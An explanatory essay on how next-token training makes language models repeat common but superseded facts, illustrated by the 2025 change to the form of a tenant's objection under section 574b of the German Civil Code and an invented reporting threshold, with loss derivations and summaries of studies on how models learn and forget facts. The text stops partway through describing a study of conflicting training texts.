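# Why language models trained on next-token prediction repeat common but outdated facts, including superseded regulations

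## How a language model is trained and how its facts go out of date

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of existing writing, which is the source of nearly everything the model can state without looking something up. Some of that writing goes out of date, and the model may then present outdated facts as current. Laws and technical regulations are a clear example, because a legislature can make a true statement false on a known date, while the books and web pages that repeat it remain unchanged.

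Section 574b of the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, BGB) is a small example. A tenant whose landlord ends a tenancy with proper notice can object on grounds of hardship, such as being unable to find another suitable flat on reasonable terms, and demand that the tenancy continue. Until the end of 2024 the tenant had to object in writing, which in German law means a document with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025 text form has been enough, which means a legible declaration that names the person making it and is on a durable medium, such as an email.

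The German parliament made this change in the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz*, 2024), which amended dozens of statutes. A single line of the act deals with the tenant's objection. It replaces "schriftlich" (in writing) with "in Textform" (in text form) in the first sentence of section 574b(1), and leaves the section's number and other wording unchanged. The federal law gazette published the act on 29 October 2024, and the change took effect on 1 January 2025.

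*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses the amendment for a sample question in its benchmark of German statute law. A tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025 and objects by email on 20 February. The landlord replies that the objection is void because it did not arrive as a hand-signed letter. Under the amended law, the landlord is wrong. A model could plausibly still answer that the objection fails because section 574b(1) of the Civil Code requires written form, and an email lacks the necessary handwritten signature. That reasoning is coherent and cites the right provision, and the answer would have been correct if the same events had taken place in the autumn of 2024.

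According to the legal publisher Haufe, a tenant whose landlord pointed out the right to object must object at least two months before the notice period ends, or the landlord can refuse to continue the tenancy for that reason alone. A tenant who emailed an objection in time, but after the deadline reads a chatbot's outdated answer that emails do not count, may give up a valid objection.

### From text to weights

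Before training, software divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a long German compound such as *Kündigungswiderspruch* (objection to termination) tends to be split into several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

To train a language model by next-token prediction, software feeds it a stretch of real text, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token the writer used, and adjusts the model to make that token a little more probable in that context. The software repeats this step an enormous number of times.

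A tenancy handbook from 2015 might complete the sentence "The tenant must declare the objection in" with "writing", while a magazine article from 2025 might complete it with "text form". Training on each document makes the model more likely to continue the sentence as that document does, and no step in the training procedure checks which version is true today. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about reasoning, which is that this kind of training rewards locally coherent text whether or not one statement logically follows from another. An answer that gives a tenant the outdated rule can still be locally coherent.

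The adjustments change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into probabilities. A large model has billions of weights, and none of them is a labelled, dated entry for section 574b. Whatever the model has retained about the tenant's objection is spread across weights that also affect how it handles many unrelated sentences. A developer therefore can't update the rule in the model by replacing one word with two, as Parliament could in the Civil Code.

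Developers train a language model on a body of text called the corpus, which typically includes web pages, books, articles and computer code. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is next-token prediction on the corpus. The resulting model continues text but is not yet trained to answer questions. If it receives a tenant's question, it may well continue with a second question, as a page of frequently asked questions would.

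Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers and reward it for answers that people or automated checks rate highly. The model learns to answer directly, in full sentences and in a helpful tone. Post-training can also correct particular facts, but the example answers cover only a small fraction of what the corpus covers. The model uses the same tone for everything, so it states an old rule as confidently as a current one.

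Developers also have to stop collecting text at some point, and the date they give as the end of the training data is called the stated cutoff. As Prior and colleagues note, the knowledge in a model's weights is fixed once training is complete, so every later amendment makes the model's knowledge of the law more outdated. The stated cutoff is only a rough guide to how outdated that knowledge is, since a model's knowledge of a given source often best matches an earlier date, called its effective cutoff.

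Many assistants can now search the web or a document collection and add what they find to the prompt before answering, a technique called retrieval. Without retrieval, the answer is closed-book, meaning the model can use only its weights and the question.

### Three ways to miss the current rule

Suppose that a model gives the tenant the old rule in a closed-book answer. There are three explanations, and they call for different remedies.

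**The current rule is absent from the training text.** If that text ends in 2022, it contains only the old version of section 574b. Rewording the tenant's question will not help, because the model was never trained on the current rule. The model could still answer "text form", but only as a guess.

A model's stated cutoff only loosely indicates which rules are absent from its training data, because laws usually exist as text before they take effect. In a September 2024 lecture, *Widerspruch gegen die Kündigung und Fortsetzung des Mietverhältnisses (§§ 574ff. BGB)*, Siegmund (2024), a presiding judge at a regional court, explained that the version then in force required a tenant's objection to termination to be in writing. She added that parliament had adopted a new version on 26 September, which would allow an email or a computer fax. The gazette published it a month later. A corpus that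 ends in November 2024 could therefore contain the new rule in both the lecture and the gazette, even though the rule was not yet in force. Prior and colleagues classify a change as post-cutoff when the new version comes into force after the cutoff. That is a sensible way to build a test, but it does not guarantee that a model never saw the new wording.

**The current rule is in the corpus, but older text outweighs it.** A corpus that runs into 2025 could include both the landlords' magazine Haus & Grund (2025), which reported that tenants may now object by email or fax, and an undated guidebook chapter, *Schutz des Mieters durch die Sozialklausel*, which states that the objection requires written form and cites section 574b(1). Siegmund's lecture would add weight to both sides. She describes the writing requirement as part of the version currently in force, and the word "currently" remains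 in the text although the rule has since changed.

The official announcement of the change may do less to correct the imbalance than one would hope. The relevant line in the Bundesgesetzblatt is an editing instruction that gives a section number, the old word and the new words, without mentioning tenants or emails. To answer the tenant's question from it, a model would have to combine it with the text of section 574b and the definition of text form in section 126b. A model can learn the answer much more directly from an article that states the result in a sentence.

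**A model can learn the current rule and still give the old one.** It might give the outdated answer "in writing" when asked in general terms how a tenant objects to a termination, but correctly give text form when asked what the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act changed about the tenant's objection. The current rule is then a dispreferred fact, which the model can produce when suitably prompted but does not give by default. An absent fact is a current fact that the model never learned.

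In practice, a rule that is outnumbered in the training text by mentions of an older one is hard to distinguish from a rule that was left out entirely. If the text mentions the newer rule only a handful of times among thousands, the model may not learn it in any usable form, or may learn it so weakly that only the right question brings it out. Someone without access to the training text can test only whether the model learned the rule, by trying prompts that don't give the answer away. If many such prompts fail, the model probably never learned the rule, but the rule could have been either missing from the training text or rare in it.

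A model can repeat an outdated rule because of staleness, frequency bias, or both. Staleness is the gap between the training text and the facts at the time of the question. Frequency bias is the tendency to give the answer that was most common in the corpus, whether or not it is correct. If the corpus contains only the old version of a rule, staleness alone explains the error, because there are no competing versions. If the corpus contains the current rule but has more text stating the old one, frequency bias causes the error, and it can do so because much of the corpus is stale. If the model has learned the current rule but still gives the old one, staleness is not enough to explain the error. Frequency bias is then the most likely cause, though the wording of the question and post-training can also affect which version the model gives.

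Frequency bias can also affect facts that have never changed. If a popular misconception is more common in the corpus than the correct account, a model may repeat the misconception.

### Outdated answers and invented ones

People who write about language models often use the word "hallucination" for any confident falsehood. Mohsin and colleagues do this, and count both the ageing of training text and contradictions within it among the sources. This broad usage is reasonable if all that matters is whether the reader ends up with a false belief. It is less useful to someone who has to catch the errors, because outdated rules and invented rules leave different evidence.

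A model might tell the tenant that section 574b requires an objection by registered post within ten days. No version of the section, before or after the amendment, contains this requirement, so a lawyer who looks for a source will find none and realize that the answer is wrong.

The same lawyer can easily find sources for the writing requirement. Section 574b exists and governs the form of the objection. The guidebook chapter supports the answer, and a judge's lecture seems to support it if read quickly. The website of the German Tenants' Association hosts both that lecture and a later paper in which Weidt (2025) reports the switch to text form, so a search of one reputable site can turn up either version. Checking only that the cited source exists and supports the claim will not catch the outdated answer.

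The as-of date is the date for which an answer must be correct. The invented rule is wrong for every as-of date, but the writing requirement is right for any objection that a tenant declared before 1 January 2025. A court hearing a dispute about such an objection today would still have to apply the requirement. In law, the as-of date is often the date of the events, not the date of the question.

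The date of the events does not always determine which rule applies. The Act that changed section 574b also replaced written form with text form for long commercial leases. For leases that existed before 1 January 2025, the Bundesgesetzblatt text keeps the old version in force up to and including 1 January 2026, unless the parties agree to change the lease in the meantime. Throughout 2025, two neighbouring shops could therefore be subject to different rules, depending on when each lease began. A model that had replaced the old rule with the new one would have been wrong about many leases.

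To catch an outdated answer, the lawyer therefore has to compare it with the wording in force on the as-of date, and has to be careful about where that wording comes from. The German Law Archive, which publishes English translations of German statutes, cautions that it does not constantly update them and that some parts may be outdated. Gesetze im Internet, the federal government's statute website, warns that its translation of the Introductory Act to the Civil Code may lag behind the German text. Someone who checks a model's answer against an outdated translation may find the same superseded rule there, under the correct section number.

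## Why minimising prediction error rewards the most common version of a fact

The 2015 tenancy handbook and the 2025 magazine article train the model on different endings for the same sentence. If the words before the ending are identical in both documents, the model has only one set of probabilities for both. With enough training, those probabilities settle at the proportions in which the two versions occur in the corpus, because these proportions minimise prediction error. The formula for prediction error contains no term for truth or legal validity.

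### The loss and its minimum

Developers measure prediction error by the cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.61 nats. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over the corpus.

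Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write this loss for whole texts, as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text from the training distribution. For the next token after one particular piece of preceding text, the loss is:

Loss(q) = −Σ p(y) ln q(y)

The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. The number p(y) is the share of corpus passages with this preceding text that continue with y, and q(y) is the model's probability for y.

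The model must use the same q for old and new passages if their preceding text is identical. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) formally defines the distribution for the next symbol as depending only on the symbols before it.

Now take a rule that has only two versions in the corpus. Let p be the share of passages that state the old one, and q the model's probability for it. The loss becomes:

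Loss(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Its slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). At the minimum the slope is zero, so p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, which simplifies to q = p. The second derivative, p/q² + (1 − p)/(1 − q)², is always positive, so this is the only minimum.

The same holds for any number of versions. Using q instead of the true corpus shares p increases the average loss by Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1, this sum is never negative, and it is zero only if q(y) equals p(y) for every token.

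Prediction error depends only on how often each version of a fact appears in the corpus and the probability the model assigns to it. A passage that states the law in force therefore counts as much as one that states a repealed law.

### Eighty old passages and twenty new ones

Suppose that an imaginary regulation requires employers to report any injury that keeps a worker off work for more than three days, and that an amendment raises the threshold to seven. The corpus contains 100 passages with the words "Employers must report any injury that keeps a worker off work for more than". None of them has a date, and the text before the gap is the same in all of them. Eighty continue with "three" and twenty with "seven". Four possible predictions would cost the following, in nats:

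| Probability of "three" (old) | Probability of "seven" (current) | Cost per old passage | Cost per new passage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 3.69 |

The prediction in the last row would serve an employer best today, but its error is more than seven times that of the first row. Near-certainty about the old threshold also has a higher error than the 80/20 split, though by far less. The objective therefore favours giving each version a probability that matches its share of the training text, which leaves the common version with the most probability without excluding the rare one.

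The individual training steps lead to the same result. Each passage with "three" pushes the model towards "three" with a force proportional to 1 − q, the probability the model gives to other answers. Each passage with "seven" pushes it away from "three" with a force proportional to q. At q = 0.8, the eighty old passages exert a total force of 80 × 0.2 = 16, and the twenty new ones exert 20 × 0.8 = 16 in the opposite direction. These forces cancel, so further training on the same passages does not change the probabilities.

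A language model is more likely to repeat an outdated rule than a misprint. Twenty writers who copy a superseded threshold all give the same number, and each copy raises the probability the model assigns to it. If the writers each made a different misprint instead, each wrong number would appear only once.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours true statements for some reason other than their frequency, such as that they fit together better. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would therefore give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million weights, gave the correct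 solution 59% of the probability that it divided between the correct solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could produce. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below half to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

A superseded threshold resembles the consistent false rule, since every passage that states it gives the same value. However, the result varied with the kind of false rule. In a further experiment with another kind, the correct solution got 55.6% at the same model size. The experiments also used tiny models and artificial problems. They support the derivation in a setting where the researcher controls every frequency, but they cannot rule out that a large model has some way of preferring current law.

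### From probabilities to an answer

The model produces a probability for each possible next token, so software has to choose one to show the user, a step called decoding. The simplest method is sampling, which picks a token at random according to these probabilities. An employer who asks about the threshold then gets "three" 80% of the time.

Most systems let the developer set a temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before sampling. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04. After rescaling, "three" has a probability of 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. At a temperature of 2, its probability would fall to about 67%. No temperature above zero changes which answer is most likely.

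If the software always takes the most likely token, which is what a temperature of zero means in practice, the employer gets "three" every time. A version that appears in four fifths of the relevant passages therefore appears in every answer, as would one that appears in only 51 out of 100. The same applies to the current rule once it has the majority, so when the shares are close to equal, a modest change in the corpus can reverse the answer.

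Another common adjustment discards unlikely tokens before sampling. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) describe this truncation in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* as the standard remedy for a different problem, the decline in quality as a model writes longer texts. Truncation improves quality but reduces diversity. They found that models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights accumulate error at similar rates, which may explain why developers truncate large models about as much as small ones. In the example, a rule that keeps the most likely tokens until they cover 80% of the probability would keep "three" and discard "seven", the figure in the current law.

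Asking again is therefore a poor way to check the answer. An employer who asks the question in five separate conversations, at a temperature of 0.5, has about a 74% chance of getting "three" all five times. The answers agree because the model gives "three" a high probability, and that is weak evidence of whether the amendment has taken effect.

Real answers run to many tokens, and a model can state the same threshold in dozens of ways, so the probability of a single token does not always give the probability of an outdated answer.

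### An undated question as a mixture over periods

The 80/20 split hides something that the corpus does contain, which is when people wrote each passage. Let t stand for the period in which a text was written. The probability of an answer to an undated question is then a weighted average over periods:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(t | question) P(answer | question, t)

The first factor is the probability that text with this wording comes from period t. The second is the probability that text from period t gives this answer. In the example, 80% of the matching passages were written before the amendment, and all of those give "three". The other 20% were written after it, and all of those give "seven". The sum for "three" is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

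The formula describes the probabilities a well-trained model should have. It doesn't imply that the model contains a list of periods or computes the sum.

A date in the prompt changes the first factor. Without one, the odds are 4 to 1 that the text comes from before the amendment. Suppose the employer adds a phrase, such as the current year, that is twenty times as common in the later passages as in the earlier ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 4 to 20, and the probability of "seven" rises from 20% to about 83%.

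The same phrase may not be enough if the old version has a larger lead. With 99 old passages for every new one, the date still multiplies the new version's odds by 20, but this only shifts the odds in favour of the old version from 99:1 to 99:20. The model therefore still gives "three" a probability of about 83%.

Dates are also less effective because some pages written after the amendment still copy the old threshold. If three in ten do so, the 83% chance that the model assigns to the later period yields only a 58% chance of "seven". And a date can make a less common fact more likely only if the corpus contains that fact. If the corpus ends before anyone wrote about the amendment, it contains no period in which "seven" is the usual answer.

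### Does the objective really favour outdated answers?

The conclusion can be disputed even if the algebra is correct, because real documents, unlike the undated passages in the example, usually contain clues to their age. A model that uses those clues can predict each passage better than one that ignores them, so the objective rewards learning when each version applied. On this view, next-token prediction should teach a model to distinguish the versions before and after the amendment, and outdated answers indicate poor training rather than a flaw in the objective.

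The first part of this argument is correct, and the example can show how large the reward is. Suppose some of the 100 passages include a date that shows which period they come from. Reports of a change often mention when it happened, so let 15 of the 20 new passages have a date, but only 20 of the 80 old ones. A model that ignores the dates has a total loss of about 50 nats on the 100 gaps. A model that uses them has no loss on the 35 dated passages and a total loss of about 18 nats on the rest, so training strongly favours the second model.

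That model would answer a dated question correctly. But the undated passages are 60 old ones and 5 new ones, so for an undated question it should give the outdated answer "three" a probability of about 92%, up from 80%. Learning to use dates has therefore made it worse at undated questions. The effect would be reversed if old passages had dates more often than new ones, and which pattern a corpus follows has to be measured.

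A language model lowers its loss by continuing a text the way people wrote at the time, whether that was 2015 or 2025. The loss does not train it to assume that a person who asks an undated question wants the rule in force today. When a question gives no clue to the period, next-token prediction therefore favours the answer that is most common in comparable undated text. It does not force outdated answers, though. A developer can supply the missing assumption by adding the date to every prompt, or try to instil it in post-training.

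Even when a prompt contains the decisive clue, a model may give it too little weight. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with a formula much like the mixture over periods, but the sum is over pairs of a "key" (a salient feature of the prompt) and a "task" (the kind of inference that feature suggests). Frequencies in the pretraining corpus serve as the initial weights. In one example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, the usual choice for short distances, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

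Hu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently common association can outweigh the correct one even if the prompt contains evidence against the common one. The proof relies heavily on a strong assumption, that once the prompt has brought up the two candidates, the rest of its text doesn't change their relative plausibility. According to the paper, this assumption fails when the model has seen both features together in pretraining and has learned how context shifts their importance. For an amended rule, articles that set the old and new thresholds side by side with their dates could provide that experience. Such articles might help a model more than the same number of articles that state only the new threshold.

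Experiments suggest the problem persists in practice. In one test, Hu and colleagues described a scientist in terms that broadly fitted two candidates, then added a fact that ruled one out. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many of the failures, the model had answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, so a model can have the necessary knowledge and still not apply it. The test does not establish that frequency is the reason, because the researchers observed only the models' answers. None of the questions depended on a change in the law.

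### How far Kalai's argument applies to well-known rules

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce errors even if every statement in the corpus were true. They divide plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and compare generating a valid text with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. They prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misjudges texts, minus some correction terms. If nothing in the corpus helps distinguish true statements from false ones, the model will misjudge many statements and therefore generate many errors.

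"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example, because no pattern links a person's name to a date. It shows that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This bound doesn't explain the outdated threshold, because a rule that 100 passages discuss is not a fact that occurs once, even if only one passage gives the new version. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom make mistakes about facts that are mentioned often, such as Einstein's birthday. But that date will never change, and all reliable sources agree on it. Frequent mention prevents errors only while most of the mentions are still true.

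The paper's account of the goal of pretraining still applies. The paper's ideal pretrained model matches the training distribution exactly, and it makes no errors because the paper assumes that distribution contains none. If 80% of the relevant passages are out of date, the same ideal model gives the outdated answer 80% of the time. The formal setting also does not include time. When an amendment takes effect, "three" changes from a valid statement to an error, so the model's error rate rises although its weights have not changed.

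The argument about calibration also applies here. A model is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% turn out as predicted. Kalai and colleagues point out that if scaling a group of the model's probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum. Pretraining should therefore remove such mismatches. They cite OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

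When a rule has been amended, however, the model's probabilities reflect how often each version appears in the corpus, not which version is in force. A model that is 80% confident in "three" may be perfectly calibrated for predicting undated passages from its corpus, yet wrong every time an employer asks about the current threshold.

This weakens one of the remedies that Kalai and colleagues propose. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. They suggest telling the model to answer only above a stated level of confidence, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a model that gives "three" a probability of 80% would decline to answer, which is an improvement. But if 95% of the passages were old, the model's confidence would exceed the threshold and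 it would still give the outdated answer, "three".

The paper mentions errors that a model copies from its corpus, under the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". It treats the point as self-evident and offers no formal analysis, but notes that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions. "Garbage" does not accurately describe a handbook that stated the law correctly in its year of publication, and a filter for unreliable sources would have no basis for removing it.

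### What the algebra leaves to experiment

The derivation proves that, for a given preceding text, loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies, but not that a real model reaches that minimum. A real model uses the same weights for many other contexts, may be trained on a particular sentence only a few times, and has to combine evidence from passages that word the same rule differently. Post-training then changes the probabilities. Experiments are needed to determine how close a real model gets and how often a fact must appear in training before the model can recall it.

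Experiments can, however, test the broader prediction that a model trained on next-token prediction will favour common text even when the task calls for something else. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) derives this prediction from Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output), where P(output) is how common the output is in general. If the input leaves no doubt about the answer, P(output) should not matter. But a model's estimate of P(input | output) is never perfect, so several outputs remain possible and the common ones have an advantage.

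McCoy and colleagues tested this with tasks that have exactly one right answer and are solved the same way whatever the text says. In one, GPT-4 had to decode a message in which every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the correct answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. When the task was to put a reversed list of words back in order, the figures were 97% and 53%.

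In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, replaced one word in each with a similar-looking but unlikely one, and encoded the result. When decoding these messages, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. Where the message said that people had "chanted" names for security reasons, GPT-4 decoded the word as "changed". Amendments often make the same kind of change. Parliament replaced one word of a familiar sentence in section 574b(1), so a model that favours familiar text would tend to reproduce the old law.

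The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Across five tasks, the probability of the correct answer had a statistically significant effect on accuracy for every model, except that Gemini 1.0 failed to decode any of the messages and Claude 3 showed no significant effect when forming acronyms. The models also tended to be most accurate at counting words when the total was a multiple of ten, a kind of number that is especially common in text. McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for these models, not that they are impossible. They add that other ways of modelling text would probably have the same effect, so the results do not show that next-token prediction is the only possible cause.

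The same pattern appeared in a model trained to work through problems before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It did much better overall, but its decoding accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens on the improbable ones. Developers have released several generations of reasoning models since, so these percentages are not estimates for current systems.

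Better reasoning may also help less with outdated law than with ciphers. An encoded message contains everything needed to decode it, so a model that works letter by letter can overcome its tendency to produce familiar sentences. A closed-book question about a reporting threshold doesn't include the current figure. Reasoning can help if it leads the model to recall the amendment, but it can't correct "three" to "seven" if the model never learned that the number had changed.

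## How repetition fixes a fact in the model's weights

If training ran long enough on the imaginary corpus with eighty passages for "three" and twenty for "seven", the model's probabilities would settle at 80% and 20%. A real model may be trained on each passage only once, with billions of tokens of other text before the next passage on the same rule. Some of the weights that encode the reporting threshold also encode unrelated facts, so training on the other text can make the model forget part of what it learned from one passage before it reaches the next. Whether twenty passages have a lasting effect depends on how much the model learns from each and how fast it forgets.

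### What one encounter adds, and how it fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured both. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that no model could have learned the facts already. They then resumed training OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions, and inserted the passages into the normal training text. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times with identical wording, and forty appeared ten times with different wording. The repetitions came 100 training steps apart, with about 4 million tokens in each step.

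After each step, the researchers gave the model sentences with the ending missing and recorded the log probability it assigned to the correct ending. Some sentences came word for word from a passage, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several statements from it.

The probability rose shortly after each encounter, then fell while the model trained on other text. It was usually still above its earlier level at the next encounter, so the gains added up. The first encounter produced the largest gain, and later ones added roughly equal amounts. The 7-billion-weight version of OLMo gained more per encounter than the 1-billion-weight version. But a version that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per encounter than one that had trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer training helps mainly because it brings more encounters with more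 facts.

Each equal gain in the logarithm of a probability multiplies the probability by the same factor. Suppose that "seven" starts at 0.1% and each encounter doubles it, with no fading between encounters. After five encounters it has reached only 3.2%, so a user would rarely see it. After nine it is at 51%. A fact can therefore strengthen steadily in the weights for a long time before it shows up in answers.

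The fading followed a regular curve. If t₁ and t₂ are two numbers of steps since the last peak, the share of the gain that the model loses between them is approximately:

Share lost = a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For the larger model midway through training, a was about 0.25 on paraphrased sentences after ten identical copies, meaning that the model lost about a quarter of its gain between step 10 and step 100, and another quarter between step 100 and step 1,000. Extrapolated, the curve reaches zero after roughly 95 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between encounters with a fact beyond which the model loses each gain before the next encounter and never learns the fact, however long training lasts.

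Such a threshold could keep the model from learning a minority version at all. Suppose that the 100 passages on injury reporting are spread evenly over a corpus of 2 trillion tokens. A passage with "three" then appears every 25 billion tokens, and one with "seven" every 100 billion. If the same curve applied, the model would still have about 15% of its gain for "three" when the next such passage arrived, but none of its gain for "seven", even though the corpus states this current rule twenty times.

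The 95 billion figure is a long extrapolation, since the researchers measured fading over only about 6 billion tokens. Estimates for the larger model range from about 70 billion to more than a trillion tokens, depending on the stage of training, the wording and the type of test sentence. They fell to a few billion when the researchers used much smaller training steps. The experiment recorded probabilities rather than written answers, so it does not show when OLMo would have stated a fact. Chang and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between kinds of facts, for instance where older and newer texts conflict. Amended rules create such conflicts, but the invented passages contained none.

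Varied wording slowed forgetting only a little. Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than reworded ones on every type of sentence, but the model lost those gains faster, and after 2,000 steps the two groups were about level. Early in training, the model lost 24% of its gain on paraphrased sentences with every tenfold increase in steps if it had read identical copies, and 20% if it had read reworded ones. Late in training, it lost 21% in both cases.

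The clearer benefit of rewording was that the model completed paraphrases almost as well as the original sentences. After training on identical copies, it was much better at completing the originals. This is plausibly because a model can predict identical copies by learning one string of words, whereas different wordings share little except the fact. Twenty articles that each explain an amendment differently should therefore help a model answer a tenant's question more than twenty copies of the same gazette notice would.

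Researchers later tried to counteract fading during training. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), software measured how well a model knew invented facts and adjusted, every 1,000 steps, how many paraphrases of them it inserted. The aim was to hold this measure at a level the researchers had chosen after comparing it with the model's ability to answer questions correctly, but it still fluctuated a great deal.

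### How often a fact has to appear

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gives a direct estimate of how many exposures a small model needs to learn a fact. Its researchers inserted invented facts a known number of times into the training text of models with 360 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Larger models probably need fewer exposures, since the larger OLMo model gained more from each one.

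For real facts, researchers have to estimate the number of exposures from the corpus. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an openly available model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of quiz questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

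This correlation might arise simply because questions about obscure subjects are harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this in two ways. On a second set of questions, people given the relevant background text did best where relevant documents were rare, so those questions were not harder to understand. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

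The second test is much stronger evidence that the documents cause the recall. The comparison is imperfect because the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened training by the same proportion, which made the second model slightly worse in general.

Kandpal and colleagues also compared five corpora that different groups had collected separately. The same facts tended to be common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. If this holds for legal text, an amendment that is rare in one developer's corpus is probably rare in the others too. A tenant who asks chatbots from three companies the same question may then get the same superseded rule from all three.

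*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) followed the relation through training by testing successive versions of OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. After 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was 0.93. The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens but already as strong after 125 billion. Recall in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and hardly improved after that.

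A correlation of 0.93 describes the average trend, but frequency predicts recall of individual facts less well. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separated the facts OLMo recalled from those it did not. In English, this threshold was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of facts correctly. OLMo recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall every one would have been almost as accurate. In the other languages, the thresholds classified between 60% and 84% of facts correctly, depending on the language.

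Many of the exceptions were facts that OLMo recalled in a language in which they were rare. Liu and colleagues attribute these to transfer from English, mostly for names and for questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is on. Such transfer is unlikely to help with the form requirement in section 574b, because few English texts discuss it and the answer is not a name. However, German was not among the 12 languages, and none of the facts were legal rules. Liu and colleagues also did not alter the corpus, which they say would be necessary to establish cause.

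### When training texts contradict each other

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested two conflicting versions of the same facts against each other, which none of the studies above did. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two biographies of each, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. One version was in one style, such as a newspaper report, and the other was in a different style, such as a novel. They then trained Llama 2, an existing model with 7 billion weights, on five texts of each version. The preference score is the percentage of test statements for which the model gave the first style's version the higher probability, so 50% means no preference.

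Newspaper style scored 64% against novels and 61% against social media posts. Scientific reports did about equally well against both and tied with newspapers. Text with correct spelling scored 60% against text with errors, but the advantage was large for birth dates and absent for subjects of study. Newspapers still beat novels when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching styles. In Pythia, another model family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

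Li and colleagues suspected that models acquire such preferences because formal text more often agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers. For some people, they added neutral texts that mostly confirmed what the first group had printed. For others, the training data contained only one biography from each group, so the model could choose between the two only by each group's record on other people.

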